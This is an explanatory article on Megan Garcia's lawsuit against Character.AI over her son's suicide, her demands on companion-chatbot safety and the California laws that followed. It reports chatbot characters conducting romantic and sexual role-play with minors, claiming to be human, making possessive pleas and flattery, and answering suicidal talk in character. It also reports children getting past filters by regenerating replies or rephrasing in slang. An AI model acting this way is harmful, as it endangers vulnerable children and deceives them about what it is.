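# Megan Garcia's positions on what companion-chatbot companies owe children

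## Megan Garcia, the lawsuit and the record of her views

Megan Garcia is a lawyer in Orlando, Florida, who campaigns for rules on chatbots that children use. Her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after about ten months of conversations with characters on an app called Character.AI. In October 2024 Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She has since asked companies and lawmakers for several protections: no sexual content for minors, a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, protection against emotional dependence, legal accountability for design, age checks and, eventually, no access for people under 18. The parties agreed to settle her lawsuit in January 2026, and her account of what happened was never tested at trial.

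### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text before it. A companion chatbot is meant mainly to simulate a personal relationship, for example as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, rather than to answer questions or do tasks. Some people also use general assistants as companions. Matthew Raine, who testified beside Garcia in the Senate in September 2025, said his 16-year-old son had started using ChatGPT, a general assistant, for homework and came to confide in it. NPR's report on the hearing cited a survey by the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

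Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were engineers at Google, where they developed LaMDA, a language model for dialogue. In 2021 they tried to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to allegations summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and as a mobile app in 2023. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed its language model and rehired both founders.

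Users of the app began by choosing a character, such as a celebrity, a fictional figure, a tutor or a therapist, or by making their own. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which opened Garcia's case, describes how users made characters. They typed a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and an opening greeting, and could add a longer "definition", usually some sample dialogue. The company's model then generated everything the character said except the greeting. A character's creator could not read other users' conversations with it. Garcia's lawyers used this arrangement to argue that the words came from the company and not from the users who had invented the characters.

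Much of the design imitated a real person. Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and an ellipsis appeared beside the character's name as if someone were typing. Garcia's lawyers alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. A voice feature reached paying subscribers in late 2023 and all users by about March 2024. The basic service was free, and a premium version with faster replies cost $9.99 a month.

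Character Technologies advertised "AIs that feel alive", able to "hear you, understand you, and remember you". Garcia says the app was rated suitable for ages 12 and over until August 2024. In her original complaint, she said it was rated safe for children under 13, but Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company claimed the platform was safe for minors aged 13 and up. In all three versions, a 14-year-old was an expected user.

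### What Garcia says happened to her son

The public account of Sewell's last year comes almost entirely from Garcia and her lawyers. The court repeated it in its May 2025 order, but only because a judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

By this account, Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked with several characters, including one labelled a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), but mostly with figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and sexual. In one, the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. Garcia's lawyers alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the junior varsity basketball team and later paid for the premium version. In an undated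 journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with her.

His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it on 28 February and told the Daenerys character he would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he came home right then, the character replied, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

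Neither of those last lines mentions suicide. Garcia reads the reply as encouragement, since her son had already confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. The reply could also be a language model continuing a love story, with no way to detect what "home" might mean to this user. That would still be a failure to detect danger, but it would need a different remedy. The public record of the conversation is incomplete. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told senators that her lawyers had reviewed further messages from his final minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

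The complaint dates the death to 28 February 2024. The court's order misprints the year as 2025 in one place, and Harrison Dupré wrongly puts the death in April 2024.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Garcia's lawyers filed the complaint in the federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. It named Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company Alphabet, which Garcia dropped from the case the following April. The main claims rested on product liability, which holds a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product or from a failure to warn about it. Other claims alleged negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties disagreed most about Google's role. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had supplied money, staff and technology, which made it a co-creator of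 the app. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and had only invested in the company and sold it services.

All the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In an order dated 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, the judge dismissed only one claim. She declined at that stage to accept the defendants' free-speech defence, and she treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design. On negligence, she held that the defendants had a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and were in a position to control that risk. The dismissed claim was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct Garcia complained of was aimed at Sewell, not at her.

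The judge left open whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders personally and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the question. Shazeer then renewed his objection, and her lawyers were still opposing it in September 2025.

The case never reached a jury. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed an agreement between Garcia and Character Technologies, both founders and Google. CNN also reported that the defendants had settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida filing, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, described "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them". The filings disclosed no terms and, as Fortune (2026) noted, contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then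 dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Nine months later, CNN still wrote only that the company had "agreed to settle" the five cases, in a story republished by Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

That story concerned the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

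On 2 December the company announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims that the company holds. The new owner will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Both sales need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026. Neither announcement mentions the families' settlements.

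### What no court decided

In May 2025, the court ruled that Garcia's allegations, if true, would support most of her legal claims. No court found that Character.AI caused Sewell's death, that the app was defective, that the defendants were negligent or that Google shared the responsibility.

Both sides would have found causation hard to argue at trial. The complaint describes a boy who downloaded the app and declined within months. This fits Garcia's account, but he may instead have been becoming unwell for other reasons and relied on the app as he did so. A jury would have had to weigh his diagnosis, his therapist's opinion about social media (formed without knowledge of the chatbot) and the loss of his phone five days before he died. It would also have had much more direct evidence in his journal and the full chat logs, which the public has seen only in part.

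In court, the defendants relied mostly on legal arguments, saying that the First Amendment barred the claims, that Character.AI was not a product and that they had owed Sewell no duty. Outside court, the company offered sympathy and pointed to changes it had made. Kathryn Kelly, a spokesperson, told NPR in September 2025 that it had invested "a tremendous amount of resources in trust and safety" and listed a separate experience for under-18s, a feature giving parents some insight into their children's use, and notices in every chat that a character is not a real person. The company also added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it barred minors from open-ended chat. Because these measures came after Sewell's death, they do more to meet Garcia's demands than to rebut the claims in her lawsuit.

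### Where she has stated her views

Garcia has spoken in several capacities, and some of the strongest language that circulates under her name is her lawyers'. The main occasions are these:

| Date | Occasion | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Original complaint | Her lawyers', on her behalf |
| October 2024 | Press release on the lawsuit | One quotation from Garcia; the rest is her lawyers' |
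| October 2024 | First press interviews | Her own, as reporters selected them |
| From 2025 | Hearings in state legislatures | Her own |
| 1 July 2025 | Second amended complaint | Her lawyers' |
| 16 September 2025 | Testimony to a US Senate subcommittee | Her own, in a written and a spoken version |
| 28 October 2025 | Press conference | Her own |
| April 2026 | Parents' letter | A joint statement with other parents |
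| 2025 and 2026 | Later interviews and profiles | Her own, as reporters selected them |

Later press coverage includes pieces by the BBC, NBC News and *Time*, which her lawyers at Tech Justice Law list on their case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. CBN News' *AI Warning* (28 July 2026) features both Garcia and Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr.

The complaint is the least reliable guide to Garcia's personal views. Lawyers write complaints to preserve every available claim, and many of the allegations in this one, especially those about Google, are made "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes them but cannot yet prove them. Garcia first speaks for herself in the press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*. In it, she said she wanted to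 warn families about "deceptive, addictive AI technology" and to demand accountability from the company, its founders and Google. She did not ask there for any particular safeguard or for an age limit. The often-repeated line that "the platform itself is the predator" comes from the same release, but Meetali Jain, one of her lawyers, said it.

The Senate testimony is Garcia's fullest statement in her own name, and its written and spoken versions differ. She wrote that Shazeer "has bragged" that Character.AI was meant to replace "your mom" rather than Google, but told the senators that he "has joked" about it, according to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). In her spoken opening statement she urged the senators to act quickly, but her six requests appear only in the written version. She asked Congress to protect the state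 product liability and consumer protection laws under which families can sue, and to prohibit "romantic or sensual" chatbot outputs to children. She also asked it to require safety testing, crisis protocols and age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age). She wrote that parents should have access to their children's data and that companies should not be able to use the First Amendment as a defence for child exploitation. Finally, she asked Congress to continue investigating the industry.

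## Safeguards inside the product: sexual content, crisis response and emotional dependence

Two of the six requests in Garcia's Senate testimony, on sexual content and crisis protocols, concern how a chatbot should treat a child who is still using it. Garcia repeatedly raises emotional dependence as an accusation in the testimony, but none of the six requests is for protection against it. She came closer to naming a remedy later, in written answers to Senator Cory Booker (Garcia, 2025). The answers are in the first person, but her lawyers signed them. They are undated and cite a newspaper article of 2 October 2025.

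### Sexual and romantic content

In her testimony of 16 September 2025, Garcia asked Congress to prohibit AI companies from letting their chatbots "engage our children with 'romantic or sensual' outputs". The phrase "romantic or sensual" seems to refer to Meta, whose leaked internal guidelines called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the passage Senator Josh Hawley read aloud in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. Hawley added that Meta had since promised to revise its rules.

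The word "romantic" makes this demand too broad for a filter for explicit language to satisfy. A company would have to know or estimate which users are children, then stop its characters from flirting with them, declaring love or playing a boyfriend or girlfriend, even when the child started it. Garcia also wants the block to be one that children cannot bypass. In her answers to Booker, she described a Character.AI filter that hid a reply if it might break the rules, but the child could then press return repeatedly until the model produced a version that got through.

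Her main reason is that an adult who had sent a child the messages the chatbots sent Sewell "would be in prison". She wrote that the messages were sexual abuse. The comparison is convincing about what the child experiences, since the words are the same whoever sends them. Another mother at the hearing, who testified as Jane Doe, said a psychologist had played down her son's experience because a chatbot "isn't real". She said the psychologist then agreed at once that it would have been more serious with a human sender. The comparison is weaker on guilt, because prison punishes a person who chose to send a message to a child, and Garcia does not claim that anyone at Character Technologies wrote or approved these particular messages. It does support placing a duty on the company that built the system and charged for it, which is a matter for civil law.

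Garcia also believes the content serves a commercial purpose. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why companies send children such messages, she answered, "I believe it's for engagement." She said that teenagers are curious about sex and that sexual talk, which the chatbot often starts, helps keep them in conversation for hours. She cited no company document for this. The behavior may also be unintended, since a language model trained on romantic fiction tends to continue a romance whatever its maker intends. Either way, a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to interrupt them.

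The test Garcia cites in her testimony supports both readings. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes 50 hours of conversation that the advocacy group and another, Heat Initiative, held with 50 Character.AI characters. Adult researchers posed as five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered each account as a child's and told each character the child's age within the first five minutes. (The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the minimum.) They picked ten characters likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. After 15 minutes with each character, they continued for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that introduced ideas unprompted.

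The researchers counted 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

All the grooming conversations involved characters with adult personas, some of which told the child to hide the relationship from parents. Character.AI's filters blocked several explicit messages, which counts against the idea that the company simply wanted children to see sexual content. But the romance continued despite the blocks. After one block, a character urged the 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private.

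These figures show that a child could easily encounter such content in 2025, but not how often real children did. The researchers chose the characters, dropped the dull ones and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and the totals do not separate those cases from the ones a character started. When a newspaper tested Meta's chatbots, Meta made a similar objection, calling the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Garcia can answer that objection with the explicit messages she attached to her testimony, which a real 14-year-old had received.

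The count also depends on a wide definition of harm. ParentsTogether Action's list of grooming behaviour includes flirting, excessive praise, cuddling and picking someone up. That makes sense for a 34-year-old teacher alone with a 12-year-old pupil, but much less for a 16-year-old who asks a chatbot to help write a story in which two classmates fall in love. Garcia's wording could also forbid that story, since the output would be romantic and the user a child. Jenny Radesky, the paediatrician who advised on the test, said curiosity about sex is natural in teenagers and objected mainly to the power relations the characters acted out.

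One could draw the line at romance directed at the user, since a chatbot can help with a story about two other people without becoming the user's partner. On Character.AI, however, the story and the relationship were often the same thing. Sewell's conversations with the Daenerys character were also fan fiction, in which he played a part. An exemption for fiction would therefore allow much of what Garcia objects to, unless it excluded role-play in which the user is one of the lovers. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media and testified beside Garcia, distinguished between erotic and romantic exchanges. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), he would bar erotic exchanges with children outright but listed romantic role-play among the features that should be off until someone opts in.

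### Crisis protocols

In the same list of requests, Garcia wrote, "Require clear age assurance, safety testing, and crisis protocols for AI products". She did not define a crisis protocol, but her account of what Character.AI lacked implies that the system should detect the risk, say that it is not human, direct the child to a person who can help, and notify an adult. She had made much the same complaint to a California Assembly committee on 8 July 2025. In the Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025), she says the chatbot never referred her son to a crisis line and "didn't even break character".

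Detection may have been the easiest of the four, at least at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis of the bill Garcia was supporting, reprints part of the chat from the *New York Times*. Sewell told the Daenerys character plainly that he thought about suicide, and it replied, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." The reply fitted the subject, but it was a lover's reply and gave him no route to help. His later messages about coming home were ambiguous, and a system would have needed to connect them with what he had said before to catch them.

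In her answers to Booker, Garcia argued that developers could label and block exchanges about self-harm, as they already do with exchanges that might infringe copyright or break their content policies. She believed they had not done so because a user's death, unlike copyright infringement, had so far carried no legal risk. She asked that products not continue conversations about self-harm from one session to the next, that developers alert rescue services when someone is in crisis, and that they store nothing about a user's mental health.

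The last request conflicts with the first step. A system that keeps no record of a child's earlier suicidal statements cannot use them to interpret an ambiguous message a week later. A company could perhaps keep a safety flag that the model never uses to personalise its replies, but Garcia does not discuss this in her answers. She does acknowledge that ending a conversation abruptly "could make a person in crisis feel worse". Her solution is that products should not engage in such exchanges in the first place, but this does not settle what the chatbot should do when a child brings the subject up. ParentsTogether Action says companies should immediately connect these users to professional help and should not throw them off the platform without support.

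Tests from 2025 suggest that even the simpler steps often failed. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) described tests that Common Sense Media ran with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, using accounts that modelled teenagers. When testers' messages clearly contained self-harm or suicide content, Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five. In one case, a tester using a 14-year-old's account said they intended to die immediately. Meta AI urged the tester to talk to someone but gave no crisis resources, then confirmed that the conversation was private. The *Washington Post* reviewed the tests and reproduced many of the results. However, the tests covered Meta's assistant, not Character.AI, and Torney's testimony does not give the number of conversations behind the one-in-five figure.

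When a tester playing a depressed 13-year-old in the ParentsTogether test tried to describe self-harm, Character.AI blocked the message and offered a helpline. The tester then rephrased the message in slang, and the character answered approvingly. A helpline message may also achieve little if the conversation continues. According to Klobuchar's summary of Matthew Raine's written testimony, ChatGPT referred his son to a suicide hotline several times but kept talking about suicide when he ignored the referrals.

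Torney blames part of the problem on long conversations, which he says crowd the safety instructions out of the text the model can take into account. A test published in January 2026 also found that guardrails weakened over longer interactions with chatbot characters (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Two characters eventually supported a user's plan to come off antidepressants, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice over a doctor's. This finding is about medication and gives no newer figure for responses to suicidal statements, so the one-in-five result may not hold for chatbots at the end of 2026. The weakening over time does suggest that a test made of short exchanges could miss the failures that matter most for a child who talks to a character for months.

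Notifying an adult is the most contested step. At the Senate hearing, Klobuchar asked Garcia whether parents are entitled to be told that their child talks to a chatbot and when those conversations point to danger. Garcia said yes. She was more specific in her written answers to Booker, saying that if a parent has linked the child's account to their own, the developer should inform the parent immediately. She cited a *Washington Post* columnist's test of ChatGPT's new parental alerts, in which the email arrived about 24 hours after the worrying conversations. She wrote that this would probably be too late in a real crisis.

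Her own case is a good argument for such alerts, because an alert would have given Sewell's parents and therapist the fact they were missing.

Other children have reason to fear an alert to their parents. One of the ParentsTogether personas told a character that she was attracted to girls and that her parents had suggested a conversion therapy camp. If she had also said she was suicidal, an alert could have exposed her to the parents she feared. Children who know that a chatbot reports to their parents may also say less to it or open a second account, which Garcia concedes in her answers is easy on ChatGPT.

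Limiting alerts to imminent danger would reduce this harm, though it would not help a child in danger from their parents. Torney suggests that children should know what is monitored and why, and that parents should see topics and patterns of use without a loss of privacy. In her testimony, Garcia speaks of notifying "an adult", which could include a school counsellor or another trusted person. She has not said who should choose that adult, or how a company would reach them.

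### Emotional dependence

Garcia told the Senate that companies had understood for years that "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance". She named six features that she believes create this dependence. The table gives the supposed effect of each, with an example from a test or from her own evidence.

| Feature | Supposed effect on a child | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human mannerisms | The child treats the program as someone who cares | Characters told ParentsTogether Action's testers that they were real people and invented credentials |
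| Sycophancy | Constant agreement makes human friends seem difficult | Chatbots in the Consumer Federation of America test regularly flattered the user |
| Long conversations | Time with the chatbot replaces time with people | Character.AI set testers no clear time limit, and characters answered every message |
| Memory | The chatbot seems to know the child as a friend would | Garcia says ChatGPT's memory was on by default under its new parental controls |
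| Constant availability | The child turns to the chatbot first when upset | Characters sent notifications after testers stopped talking |
| Possessiveness | The child feels guilty about leaving and drifts from family | Characters claimed to feel abandoned while the user was away |

The mechanism is plausible. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the senators that puberty makes young people unusually sensitive to social feedback before they can stop themselves from staying online too long. A chatbot's agreement gives them that feedback without effort. He also said that children learn empathy and compromise from the small conflicts in human friendships.

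Evidence that the features cause dependence is weaker. The 173 instances of "emotional manipulation and addiction" in the ParentsTogether test are messages the characters wrote, and no child took part who could have become attached. The adult researchers all reported some compulsion to continue longer than they had meant to. That is suggestive, but there were few of them, they knew what they were looking for, and nobody compared them with people using a plainer chatbot. The same report cites a survey in which 52% of teenagers used AI companions at least several times a month, but that level of use is weak evidence of dependence.

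Prinstein's strongest claim was that the quality of adolescents' relationships predicts their health and even their mortality 40 years later. That research concerns relationships between people, so it applies here only if chatbots replace those relationships, and a lonely teenager may have few to replace. Asked about long-term effects, Prinstein said "we need desperately more research", because the technology was so new. The California Senate analysis also quotes OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, in which the company expected that social relationships with AI might benefit lonely people while possibly harming healthy relationships. Studies that follow children over time could separate these effects, ideally by comparing versions of a chatbot with and without a given feature. Studying heavy users at a single point in time cannot show whether they were lonely before they started using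 the chatbot or became lonely because of it.

There is also a practical objection, which is that most of the six features have ordinary uses. Remembering a pupil's mistakes makes a tutor better, and a warm tone may help a shy child practise conversation. A law against "dependence" would need to define when warmth or memory becomes harmful. Possessiveness is the easiest to rule out, since a child gains nothing from being told that a program suffers when they leave.

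Warnings would be a lighter remedy than redesign. Garcia's lawsuit accused Character Technologies of designing its product badly and failing to warn about it, but none of her six requests to Congress is for a warning. However, she wrote to Booker that she had known to guard her son against social media but was "completely unaware" of the dangers of chatbots. A higher age rating in the app store or a prominent warning might have alerted her.

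Warning children that a character is not real is less promising, because people can become attached to something they know is artificial. The character may also contradict the warning by claiming to be human. Garcia therefore favours changes to the product. She called parental controls "superficial fixes" that come too late to affect the design, and compared them to asking drivers to work out how an emergency brake should be built. She wrote that developers should have to show before launch that a product poses no "potentially irreversible developmental risks" to young people, and should recall any product they released without doing so. Torney also doubted that parental controls could fix a system engineered to be addictive and sycophantic, but he did recommend time limits, quiet hours and break reminders.

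A test before launch is harder to design than Garcia's brake analogy suggests. A brake test gives a clear result within minutes, but dependence develops over months, and a company cannot ethically wait to see whether its chatbot harms children. A regulator would probably have to test for features that could encourage dependence, for example by checking whether a character pleads with users not to leave.

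### California's SB 243

California's Senate Bill 243 was the first law to require companies to meet several of these demands. Garcia campaigned for it from Florida. She held a press conference with its author, Senator Steve Padilla, and testified at several hearings, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. At a July hearing, she said her son "might still be alive today" if such a law had been in force and suicide protocols had been in place. The bill passed the Senate 33–3 and the Assembly 59–1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

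California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users of any age unless they have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details. Operators must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

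The operator has further duties only when it knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the child that the chatbot is AI and, by default, repeat this every three hours in a continuing conversation, along with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

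The law comes closest to meeting Garcia's demand for crisis protocols. It covers detection, disclosure and referral, but does not require anyone to notify a parent or another adult. Its provisions on sexual content fall well short of her wording, since a character could carry on a long written romance with a 14-year-old without doing either of the things the law names. The law does little about emotional dependence beyond the break reminder. Garcia told the Senate that Character.AI's users spent more than two hours a day on the app on average. A user who spent two hours in one sitting would not see the reminder, which appears after three.

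The March 2025 draft of the bill did more about dependence than the enacted law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. It would also have required regular outside audits. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposed the bill at that stage, and neither provision is in the enacted text. Legislators later added the ban on explicit images and direct sexual encouragement.

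A year later, California took up the missing parts in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Matthew Raine's son. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists what the law adds. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulative output that fosters reliance on the chatbot. Notifications are off by default for children, usage time and conversational memory are limited, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if they know the child has already self-harmed. The senator's summary mentions no exception for a child in danger from that parent.

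## Accountability for design choices

In her Senate testimony, Garcia compared AI companies with the makers of tobacco, cars without seatbelts and unsafe toys, and asked Congress to make sure that families can hold "companies and investors" liable too. She argues that the harmful behaviour came from the product's design, that the makers knew or should have known about the danger, that they could have built something safer, and that the law should therefore treat them like any other manufacturer. The first three claims are allegations of fact that no court tested. The fourth is a legal and moral claim, and a judge accepted part of it in May 2025.

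### The argument from design

Garcia argued in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) that Character.AI was defective because its training data included sexual and self-harm material and because its characters were "counterfeit people". Her lawyers said Character.AI exploited the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with understanding it does not have. Her lawyer Meetali Jain told the press that "the deception is by design", according to the Tech Justice Law Project.

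The human mannerisms are the best evidence for this premise, because any user could see them and they did not make the app more useful as a tool. The claim about training data is harder to assess because the public has never seen the data. Nobody at the company wrote the messages Sewell received. That does not excuse the company if it could have foreseen and prevented such conversations, but it makes the argument depend heavily on what the makers knew.

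Garcia relies on Google's refusal to release the founders' earlier chatbot and on Shazeer's interviews. Shazeer said he wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology and was pleased to present language models "in a very raw form". These remarks show that he was in a hurry, but not that he expected a child to die. Research by Google employees is more useful to her. They had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text because they are used to language coming from a person. Her lawyers also cite the Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He was almost certainly wrong, but the episode suggests that such a chatbot could mislead even a specialist, and a 14-year-old more easily.

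For the premise that safer designs existed, the complaint lists seven. Some would have helped Sewell much more than others:

| Alternative design | Would it have helped Sewell? |
|---|---|
| Restrict the app to adults | Probably, if the age check worked |
| Charge every user the premium fee, to keep children out | Doubtful, since he paid for the premium version |
| Put clear warnings in the app | Possibly, if his parents had seen them |
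| Give users an easy way to report harm | Unlikely, since he wanted the conversations to continue |
| Offer parental controls | Possibly, if his parents had known how he used the app |
| Set protective defaults for young users | Depends on the settings |
| Remove the human-like features | Probably, if those features caused his attachment |

Garcia's lawyers wrote that safer designs would add a "negligible, if any, increase in production cost", but they also allege in the same complaint that Character Technologies thought effective safety measures would be too costly. Both could be true if the main cost came from losing users rather than from engineering. The company later adopted several such measures, which suggests that they were feasible. At trial, however, federal evidence rules would generally have stopped Garcia from using later improvements to prove that the original design was defective.

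### The legal claims and what they sought

Garcia's lawyers turned this argument into three kinds of claim: design defect, failure to warn, and negligence. A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as its maker intended. A maker fails to warn if it does not tell people about a danger they would not expect. A maker is negligent if its conduct falls short of the care that a reasonable company would have taken.

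Garcia's claims differ in how much a company must have known. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff need not prove that the manufacturer knew about the defect. Negligence requires a foreseeable risk. To show that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing.

In Florida, a plaintiff who ignored a product's warning label cannot blame the maker for an inadequate one. The defendants objected to Garcia's warning claim on this basis, saying she had not shown that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. The judge ruled that, at the outset, it was enough for Garcia to say she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger.

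Garcia asked for compensatory and punitive damages, but money was only part of it. Her lawyers wrote that, "more importantly", she wanted to stop the app from harming another child and to end the use of Sewell's data for training. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she asked the court to order warnings that the platform was unsuitable for minors and to limit how the company collected and used data. Under the unjust enrichment claim, which concerned the benefit the company had gained from Sewell's fees and data, her lawyers proposed remedies of increasing severity:

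- a full account of how the company had collected, used and shared the data of users under 18
- labels on any data it collected from minors in future, with access for outside scrutiny
- limits on using that data for training, advertising or new features
- filters against self-harm content, and the removal or retraining of models that repeatedly produced it
- deletion of models built with improperly obtained data, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement

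Deletion would have destroyed the company's main asset, but there is precedent for it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites a 2022 case in which WW International and its children's weight-loss service Kurbo had to destroy children's data and any models built from it. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, brought that case, and a private plaintiff such as Garcia would probably have had a harder time winning that remedy.

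### Is a chatbot a product?

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. Earlier plaintiffs lost, for example, when they blamed a video game for a stabbing and *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when an injured person alleged that its design distracted a driver.

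Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida followed the same distinction. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. She classed the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material as design. She held that the app was a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design. Conway added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which let Garcia connect a death that followed a conversation to a defect in the app.

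This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a taxi app. When a character writes "Uhm", the hesitation is both a design feature and part of the text. A filter for sexual messages is also a design choice, but building one requires deciding which words are unacceptable. A jury might have found the missing age check much easier to judge than the character's personality.

Conway also let Garcia pursue two claims against Google: that it had supplied a component of the app and helped to integrate it, and that it had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. Conway noted that routine business services do not count as substantial assistance, and she relied on allegations that Google had provided technology and computing power suited to Character Technologies' needs. A fund that only bought shares would be much harder to hold liable on either claim, so Garcia's request to hold "investors"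 accountable goes further than the ruling.

### Free speech as a defence

The defendants argued more broadly that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, as they do with books and games. This argument did not require the chatbot to have rights of its own. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights and compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

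The company still had to show that the output was speech. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games without showing how the two express ideas in similar ways. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI tool. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

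Garcia's lawyers have since described the order as a bigger victory than it was. Tech Justice Law writes on its case page that the judge "correctly concluded" that chatbot outputs lack the human intent needed for speech. The judge only declined to rule for the company on that question, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's critical commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, also draws attention to the order's words "at this stage".

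The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) criticises the order's "unduly narrow and dismissive approach" and argues that first rulings on a new technology have lasting effects. FIRE's page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, adds that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also published a critique, *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The case settled before an appeals court could decide the matter.

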